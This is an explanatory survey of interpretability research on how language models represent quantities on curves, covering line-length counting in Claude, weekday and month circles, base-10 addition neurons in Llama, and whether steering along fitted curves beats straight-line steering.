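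Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do this, which they named boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width match best when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key weights raise the similarity to almost 1 and shift the best match so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

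One boundary head is not enough, because its output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The researchers correctly predicted that there would be others. Boundary heads usually come in groups of about three within a layer, each with a different rotation. For example, one head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and another's between 5 and 15. Each head's output again follows a nearly straight line, but the sum of the outputs follows a curve in two dimensions that spaces the counts of remaining characters fairly evenly.

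### A flat boundary for the last decision

Late in the network, the model combines the number of characters left with the length of the word it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of the two quantities from 1 to 15. The averages for one quantity lay in a subspace nearly perpendicular to that of the other, and each set formed an only slightly curved line.

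When the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented at right angles, their sum preserves both, and a flat boundary is enough to separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it does not. If the model added both quantities to the same coordinate, eight characters left and a three-letter word would give the same total as three characters left and an eight-letter word, although only the three-letter word fits.

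The researchers fitted such a boundary to the averages and applied it to real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen token of any other kind 91 per cent of the time. Some errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word. The account is also incomplete for words made of several tokens, because the analysis used only the length of the next token.

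### Testing the explanation

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main components of the count averages from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

The researchers then changed the model's character count for the prompt about aluminium. They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters from the activation at "called", added the average for another count, and made a matching change at the word before. Changing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to control whether the model predicted a newline. This evidence is less open to the objections against distributed alignment search, because the researchers took the subspace from average activations rather than searching for one that changed the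 output.

The researchers also tested the model with a kind of optical illusion. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some of the heads that normally give weight to the previous newline give it instead to the characters @@, which can mark a sensible place to start counting. When the researchers put @@ into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads shifted some of their weight to @@, and the model no longer favoured a newline. The illusion also worked when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two texts.

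They also inserted 180 other two-character sequences. With most of them, the newline remained the model's top prediction, as it had been originally with a probability of 0.79. A few, such as >> and }}, badly disrupted the prediction. Most of these were also related to code, and many drew attention weight away from the newline in the same heads. Because the researchers had predicted the effect of @@ from what the heads do in other text, the result is good evidence that those heads matter for the count.

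### Does the same mechanism appear in other models?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in several families of open models. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so the training text probably matters more than size. In the models that did well, three components usually held 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the averages, while in Claude it took six to hold 95 per cent. Linear probes were less accurate than in Claude, with R² values of 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, and worked best several layers later.

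In Llama, the curve looks like a helix that makes one full turn in about 155 characters. The lines in this test were 150 characters long, and that near match is suspicious because any smooth sequence with two ends goes most of the way round in its top two components. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same helix in Llama, but when they extended the lines to 300 characters, it did not make a second turn within the same three dimensions. The curve is real, but its helical shape may reflect the range of the data more than the way the model counts.

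Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the curve. They measured how many characters too early the model broke each line. At a width of 150, removing the top three components raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing the three directions that their probes used to read the helix made little difference at widths up to 150. This fits Modell's point that the best directions for reading a variable need not be the ones in which a network stores it.

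Training Llama to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without scoring its line breaks, reduced the error from 13.5 characters to 7.3 across widths up to 300. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Training the model so that a one-dimensional probe gave the right count reduced it to 7.9, so most of the helix training's benefit came from a more accurate count and little from the shape. Copying only the improved helix into the original model left the error at 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix's three dimensions.

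The best evidence that the mechanism is general comes from a different task, writing sentences with a given number of words. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on this task in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. As a sentence approached its target length, three attention heads in one layer responded more and more strongly, in overlapping stages. Their keys for the target length and their queries for the current position lay on curves that lined up when the position was about equal to the target, with the same ringing as in Claude.

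The model also used these heads when it wasn't given a length. After two random strings of equal length, it predicted that a third would end at the same length. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. In ordinary text, probes built from the heads' outputs responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show the variety of uses but not how common each one is.

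### Two descriptions of one representation

Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The count is given either by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position along the curve. They likewise describe what a boundary head does either as a long list of interactions between count features and width features or as a single rotation.

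Both descriptions can be accurate, but the list is much harder to understand. The researchers call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax" and recommend looking for simpler structure once the features are known. They still needed the features to learn which quantities to look for and where. But the features' roles were unclear from examples of text that activated them. Dozens seemed vaguely about newlines until the researchers plotted their activity against known counts and widths.

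The method's main limitation is that it needs a known value for every token, so that the activations for each value can be averaged to draw the curve. A short program can supply exact character counts, but Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that labelling becomes difficult for concepts that are more complex or have no obvious scale. They describe their result as "an existence proof more than a general recipe". The analysis also took a great deal of work for one narrow skill, and they did not study how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles a width that changes partway through, or chooses among plausible next words of different lengths.

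## Do models use the circle of weekdays to calculate with weekdays?

Several language models represent weekdays and months in circles. When Llama 3.1 8B calculates with them, the circle represents the day or month named in the question, and the model finds the answer with ordinary addition in base 10. Rotation would also be a natural method, since Sunday is two days after Friday and two-sevenths of a turn further round the circle. Small networks trained only on sums of this kind do use rotation, and Claude compares a character count with a line width by rotating one curve against another.

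### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

The network turns the two numbers a and b into angles wa and wb, where w sets how fast the angle grows. It then combines their coordinates with two identities from school trigonometry:

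cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The same calculation works for weekdays. On the ideal circle, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43), and a turn of two days is (−0.22, 0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (−0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(0.97) = −0.78. The result, (0.62, −0.78), is Sunday's position.

The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so the network adds the scores from five circles, each with a different frequency w. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved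 its performance.

This network could use its circles only for arithmetic. But a language model can learn a circle of months just from which words appear together, so it may have the circle without using it to calculate.

### Changing the named day

Engels and colleagues gave language models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would have by guessing, although it has circles for both weekdays and months.

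The researchers then looked for the circle at the token for the named day. They reduced the activations to their top five principal components and fitted a circular probe, which consists of two linear readouts trained to give the cosine and sine of the day's angle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the probe's plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts:

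h = h̄ + P⁺(c − Ph̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation and c is Thursday's point on the circle. P maps an activation to its two coordinates, and P⁺ maps coordinates back to a change in the activation. The rest of the activation is set to its average because it could otherwise carry information about Monday to later layers.

In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, moving the activation to a new day's point on the circle changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the named day to the last token of the prompt. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

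As with any supervised probe, a good fit is only weak evidence for the circle. The plane from the SAE cluster is better evidence because the researchers found it without weekday labels. The SAE was trained on over a billion tokens and the probe on 49 prompts, which may explain why the SAE's plane generalized better to other layers.

None of this shows that the models calculate by rotating along the circle. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in the prompt would change the answer whether the model used rotation, ordinary addition or a memorised table. The patch makes the same replacement inside the network, so it shows where the model represents the named day but not how it calculates the answer.

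Engels and colleagues found a hint that Mistral adds days by rotating around the circle. They took the activations at the last token in layer 25 and subtracted everything they could predict from the named day alone or from the number of days alone. The remainder formed a clear circle of answers, and they suggested that the model might be using trigonometry, as the small networks do. But a model could also find the answer some other way and form this circle afterward, as it prepares to output the name of a day.

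### Numbers as a line and several circles

Language models have circles for numbers too, and their periods come from the decimal system. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and the waves

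cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the numbers would lie on a helix, going round a circle while moving along a line. The researchers call the full shape a generalised helix. The wave with period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a similar arrangement in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a separate circle for each decimal digit. Moving a digit five places round its circle often changed the number to match.

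Any smooth sequence produces slow waves, so the wave with period 100 could be an artefact, and Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about it. But smoothness can't explain the fast waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, researchers gave the model a sum with one number changed, such as 31 + 8 instead of 24 + 8. They then replaced the activation for the changed number and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer.

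| Replacement | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The original number's actual activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The same number of principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with the same number of terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. For other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the helix probably isn't the whole representation of a number.

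Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds by rotation. Attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They couldn't isolate the step where the MLPs combine the two helices. They also found the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models.

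### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for dates. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums such as 6 + 8.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspaces for the named month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either input separately at the last token. Just after it, patching the named month worked far less often, and patching the answer began to work. They found the same change at the same layer in the other tasks, although they had trained DAS separately on each.

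They then looked for circles with probes like those of Engels and colleagues. At the token for the named day or month, they found a circle throughout the network. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer becomes available at layer 18. This is only moderate evidence that the circle is absent at layer 18, because they searched just the top five principal components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found the circle of answers only after subtracting the effects of the two inputs.

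Patching between tasks gave much stronger evidence. If August is 8, six months after August is 14, and the fourteenth month is February. A model that rotated around a twelve-month circle would go straight to February and lose the difference between 2 and 14, which waves with decimal periods preserve.

| Period of the wave | Angle for 2 | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60° | 60° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
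| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |

Feucht and colleagues patched the layer-18 answer from "six months after August" into unrelated sums, and the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8 for August. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching their layer-18 answers into sums produced different numbers. Over 60 per cent of patches from month questions gave the expected total or that total plus 100, and none made the model answer with a month. The researchers suggest that answers such as 114 appear because the model may not represent a hundreds digit for month questions, which never need one.

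When Llama answered a month question wrongly, 63 per cent of patches still gave the correct total. For example, the model failed on "twenty months after October", but the patch could reveal the correct total of 30. Many of the errors must therefore arise after the addition.

The reverse patch also worked. Putting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question tended to make Llama answer "February". For months, these patches were about as accurate as Llama's normal answers, and for weekdays and hours they produced the expected answer at least 40 per cent of the time.

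The usual doubts about DAS apply less to these results. DAS never optimized a subspace for turning a month question into a number, so its training does not explain why the patches produced the right totals.

### Waves that control the answer

To see how Llama represents the total, Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on ordinary sums to detect waves of many periods. They focused on periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The probes also showed circles with decimal periods in the questions about months, weekdays and hours.

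The researchers also used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", the total is 4 + 3 = 7, so the answer is July. Turning each wave to its angle for 6 should change the answer to June. On average, this worked for all the tasks, but only after the researchers made the waves ten times larger than normal. Even then, steering mostly failed for "three months after January", though it worked for most targets with "seven months after January". These directions can control the answer, but such a large change takes the activation far outside its natural range, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on them.

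A later training experiment by Todd and colleagues supports the decimal account. They trained Llama to answer month questions more accurately and compared waves with every period from 2 to 60 at layer 18. The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 became cleaner, but the others, including the one with a period of 12, did not.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. They chose neurons whose output lay largely in the subspace DAS had found for the answers to ordinary sums. They measured Llama's accuracy with only these neurons active in that MLP, and with only these neurons switched off. The table covers weekday, month and hour questions that add no more than one full cycle.

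| Task | Intact | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to answering these questions. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so Llama must have other ways to reach some answers. The researchers also think they missed some neurons that handle longer periods, because keeping only the 28 mainly reduced accuracy on sums of two large numbers.

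The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron in this type of MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the named hour and the other on the number of hours to add. For example, one neuron's first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The trigonometric identities also require products of the two inputs. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points roughly to the angle for the total.

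Llama therefore seems to add on circles, much as the small networks do, but its circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 7 or 12. The short periods help separate neighbouring answers. Two of the neurons track whether the total is even or odd, and switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

### Passing December

Llama's mistakes also suggest that it counts from a starting point. It answered every month question correctly when the month's number plus the number of months to add was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of those with a larger total. If it used a circle to calculate, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

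This pattern depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave the same model the 144 month questions in the wording of Engels and colleagues and counted only month names as possible answers. The model got 95 per cent right, so it must have correctly answered at least nine in ten of the 78 questions that go past December. The mistakes are therefore weaker evidence for base-10 addition than the patches between tasks are.

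### How Llama numbers the weekdays

The evidence is also less consistent for weekdays than for months. Patching from weekday questions into sums gives totals that are 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, as if Monday were 5. But steering worked best when the researchers treated Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, but they are confident that it uses the addition neurons, because switching those off more than halves its accuracy.

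The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 have the same angles for 10 as for 0. These three waves can't be all that the model uses for weekdays, because they also have the same angles for 6 (Tuesday) as for 16 (Friday).

### From the circle to a number and back

Engels and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues studied different stages of the same task. The patch on the circle acts early, at the token for the named day, while the addition happens later, at the last token. In between, the model has to convert "August" into something like 8. Engels and colleagues could still control the answer after averaging out everything except the plane of the circle, so that plane seems to contain enough information for later layers to identify the day. But they patched Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so their results don't show directly that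 Llama 3.1 8B gets August's number from its circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also distinguish between whether a circle exists and whether the model calculates with it, and they doubt that the arcs between the days mean anything.

The same order of events appears in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Haim and McNamee found that changing the named month affected the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the answer at the last token worked mainly in the final third. But this order would fit many methods of calculation, so it does not show that Mistral and Qwen also add in base 10. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and only questions that count forwards. Questions that count backwards, such as "What month is four months before July?", might involve a different mechanism.

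They also did not work out how Llama turns 14 into February, the step where many of its errors arise. The circle of answers appears only after the addition, so Llama could still use a circle of months for this conversion.

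## Are the points between known values meaningful, and should steering follow the curve?

A curve through the seven weekdays also includes points between the days. Researchers who want to steer a model gradually from Monday to Thursday can either take a straight line between the two days' average activations or follow the curve through Tuesday and Wednesday. Near the end of the network, following the curve changes the model's answers in a more orderly way. Even so, recent experiments suggest that the points between weekdays don't represent anything.

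On the ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has its midpoint at (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint along the rim is (0.22, 0.97), halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's position. At the midpoint on the rim, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.90 and the other days score between −1.00 and 0.22. At the midpoint of the straight line, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20 and the others between −0.22 and 0.05. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are less than a quarter as large, so other content in the activation can more easily change the answer.

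### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B and called the curved one manifold steering. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They worked at the last token of the question in layer 28 of 32, where the model has largely settled on its answer. The experiment had four steps:

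1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average them over all questions with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday.
2. Fit a cubic spline, which is a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
3. Fit a matching curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. Average these lists by correct answer, take square roots, and fit the curve to the results.
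4. Go from one average activation to another through 50 points, once in a straight line and once along the activation curve. Insert each point into 16 prompts and average the resulting probabilities.

The square roots turn ordinary distance into a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities p and q, the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

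Before steering anything, the researchers checked whether distances between activations matched distances between outputs, measured along the output curve. They found these correlations:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for ages and letters are weaker evidence than they look. Going from age 20 to age 60 takes 40 steps along either curve, so both lengths grow with the number of ages passed. The two lengths would probably correlate strongly even if both curves went through the ages in the same scrambled order. Straight-line distances don't accumulate with each step, which puts them at a disadvantage on long sequences.

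The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any single day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), and added up these distances along the path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for the straight one, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across the four tasks, the curved route's total was about 2.8 times lower on average.

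The straight route also replaced the prompt's whole activation, while the curved route changed only the 64 components, so the shape of the path may not explain all of the difference in their results. A fairer baseline would have moved in a straight line within the same 64 components.

The curved route also passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should naturally give those answers. A chain of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through them too, so the comparison provides little evidence about the curve's exact shape between neighbouring days. The score also doesn't show whether the outputs between neighbours are natural, because the researchers fitted the output curve through only seven averages. An even split between Tuesday and Wednesday can count as natural even if the model never produces one on its own.

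### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They chose a sequence of outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting the search from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, they matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

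This is good evidence of a link between the two curves, because the search didn't target the activation curve. But the target outputs included those for the days in between, and activations close to those days' averages are an obvious way to produce those outputs. So this result, too, is stronger evidence about the known days than about the points between them.

The same approach worked on a surface. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a list of 2,048 words from a random walk across it. They then fitted a curved sheet through the average activations for the squares. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's predicted position in one direction of the grid and barely affected the other. Steering along straight lines again caused jumps.

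They also tested a small network that predicts the next video frame of a car climbing out of a valley. On the straight path between two positions, the predicted car was blurred or in an unclear place before it jumped to the end. On the curve, it moved smoothly up the hill. The car can be anywhere on the hill, so points between two known positions have an obvious meaning that anyone can check in the picture. The reported correlation of 0.99 between the two kinds of curve distance is weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated this network's "outputs" directly from distances between activations.

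### A quantity that really is continuous

Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of random numbers, and the model estimated both the average and the spread of the numbers. The activations for averages from 300 to 700, with the spread fixed at 100, lay on one smooth curve, and those for spreads from 20 to 200, with the average fixed at 500, lay on another. The researchers call these curves belief manifolds because each point corresponds to what the model currently expects. The numbers in a prompt could have any average between 300 and 350, so points between the measured ones are much easier to interpret than points between weekdays.

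The researchers tried to move the model's estimate from 300 towards 700 by changing activations in the last layer. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the predicted average passed through 500, but the spread became much too large. When they moved them along the curve, the spread stayed close to 100. Checking only the average would have missed this side effect. For example, an equal mixture of the distributions for 300 and 700 also has an average of 500, but its spread is 224.

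A wide spread can occur naturally. Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model 1,000 numbers with an average of 300 and then switched to an average of 700. The model's estimate of the average moved quickly, but its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Steering along the curve where the spread stays fixed is the right choice for changing only the average, but the model itself leaves that curve when the evidence changes suddenly.

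Knowing the curves for the average and the spread was also not enough to steer both. When the researchers added the change for a new average to the change for a new spread, the result didn't match the activations for that combination. When they steered with the directions from their probes instead of the curve through the activations, the spread stayed steady only for averages between about 300 and 500.

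When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between known values in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's colour names for hex codes (the six-character codes used on web pages) and its descriptions of temperatures also changed smoothly.

### Seven steps instead of a smooth passage

Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday experiment near the start of the network. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and fitted a curve through the average activations at the weekday token in layer 2. They steered by adding the difference between a point on the curve and the average activation for the day in the sentence. They moved this point around the curve in equal steps and measured the effect at the full stop.

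The output barely changed while the activation was near the point for one day of the week, then changed quickly on the way to the next. A plot of the total change looks like a staircase with seven steps. The contrast between the flat and steep parts grew from layer to layer, so it didn't arise only in the final conversion to probabilities.

Earlier work gave reason to expect something like this. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. They found regions where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where it changes sharply. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

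To map these regions around the weekdays, Gupta and colleagues calculated the Jacobian at points on, inside and outside the curve. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in the layer-28 activation changes with each number in the layer-2 activation. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives a single measure of sensitivity across all directions. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, and the regions of low sensitivity extended along lines from the centre through the days.

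The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Model | To movement around the ring | In all directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the steps around the ring are large. The difference in overall sensitivity is much smaller, and in GPT-2 XL it almost disappears, so the evidence is weaker for spokes than for steps.

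The steps could have appeared just because the model's vocabulary has seven separate names for the days. When the researchers removed those names from the output, the effect shrank but the seven peaks remained, so the names explain only part of the pattern.

Gupta and colleagues also take low sensitivity as a sign that the model naturally produces an activation, but this is less certain. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations withstand changes better than random ones of the same length. But how quickly the model responded right at the activation did not by itself distinguish natural activations from artificial ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes the flat regions or how reliably they mark natural activations.

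### What could lie between two days?

Engels and colleagues tested whether times of day fall between the weekdays in Mistral 7B's activations. They gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, and "morning" and "evening" had similar effects. The researchers concluded that the model can put intermediate times in the expected places on the circle, although they noted that ordinary mentions of the days left the gaps between neighbouring days empty. The test included no intervention and no comparison with phrases unrelated to time.

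Gupta and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Early and late times again shifted the activation in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented time evenly, with noon at each day's position, times close to midnight would shift the activation by about 26 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts to the times. Most of the information about time lay along another direction, at 88 degrees to the weekday plane.

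They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes). An equally large push along the direction from early to late, with its component along the ring removed, made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but not by the activation's position between two weekdays. Most of the earlier interpretation therefore doesn't hold, at least in Llama.

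Points between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activations mostly moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their distance from the nearest spoke changed little. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke. The result is least clear for neighbouring days, because the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

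Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to add more days, it became less certain of the answer, and the averages formed a series of separate circles. Uncertainty changed which circle an activation was on, but the activation's angle still indicated the day.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for natural text that fills the gaps. They collected 49,678 web page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week. When they plotted the activations directly, the points for each day were widely scattered and the gaps did not look empty. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The typical scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters. The surrounding text therefore mostly shifts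 the whole ring rather than rotating it.

This test covers only text that comes before the day. In "Tuesday night", the model hasn't yet read "night" when it processes "Tuesday". The excerpts also had to end in the name of a day, which excludes other words that might belong on the ring. Engels and colleagues found in Mistral that "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. These words show that a gap can contain something meaningful, but each names a period that includes both neighbours, not a moment between them.

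### Why the two experiments disagree

The smooth passage and the staircase come from different places in the network.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompts | Questions that need a weekday as the answer | Sentences that mention a weekday |
| Where they steered | Last token, layer 28 | Weekday token, layer 2 |
| What the activation represents there | The answer | The day in the sentence |
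| Layers left to respond | Few | Almost all |
| Change in output | Smooth | Seven steps |

The prompts don't explain the difference. When Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions from the other study, steering the weekday token at layer 2 still produced a stepwise change, and steering the last token at layer 28 still produced a smooth one. They therefore reproduced the earlier result and dispute only its interpretation.

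The effect of the layer is harder to separate from that of the token. At layer 2, the last token doesn't yet contain the answer, and by layer 22, steering the weekday token no longer changes the answer. The two experiments may therefore describe two representations, one of the question and one of the answer, rather than one ring at two depths.

Depth probably matters too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that flat regions are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. Later layers can correct a small change made at layer 2, but few layers remain to correct one made at layer 28. A smooth change near the output is therefore weak evidence of continuity. Moving between the activations for two unrelated answers, such as "cat" and "horse", might also shift probability smoothly from one to the other.

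The same fact weakens the case that weekdays are seven separate states. If early changes generally produce flat regions around natural activations, a continuous concept might also show steps when researchers move between a few of its known values. Checking this would require the same layer-2 test on a concept such as temperature or colour, including values left out when fitting the curve. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts for future work and say that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them.

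### Steering well without meaningful midpoints

Modell defines a representation manifold as the set of points produced by mapping a concept continuously into activation space, with a different point for each value of the concept. If the concept is time passing through the week, the manifold is a loop, but if it is the seven named days, the manifold is seven separate points. The average activation for each day may be in exactly the same place in both cases, so a spline through those averages doesn't show which concept the model represents.

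The curve can still be useful for steering even if the days are seven separate states. A path through Tuesday and Wednesday moves the model from one state to the next, while a straight line from Monday to Thursday may pass through regions that belong to neither. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an account of the work by Wurgaft and colleagues, describes the weekday activations as seven clusters in a rough circle. The better results from steering along the curve fit seven clusters as well as they fit a continuous ring.

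Other researchers' results give curved steering limited support. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating a concept, using six concepts and four models. They picked random points from the shape each method had found, moved the model's activation towards them, and checked whether the resulting text was about the concept. For days and years, splines did about as well as the best other methods. No method consistently did better than putting the request in the prompt.

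This benchmark tests points between the averages, but it doesn't test whether meaning changes gradually between them. For the weekday concept, text about any weekday counts as a success, so a model that switches abruptly from Tuesday to Wednesday can score as well as one that changes smoothly. Appapogu and colleagues also found that flat subspaces steered more reliably when they were centred on the concept's average activation instead of on zero. Centring mattered more than the choice of directions within the subspace, so much of a good steering method's effect may come from moving the activation into the right region.

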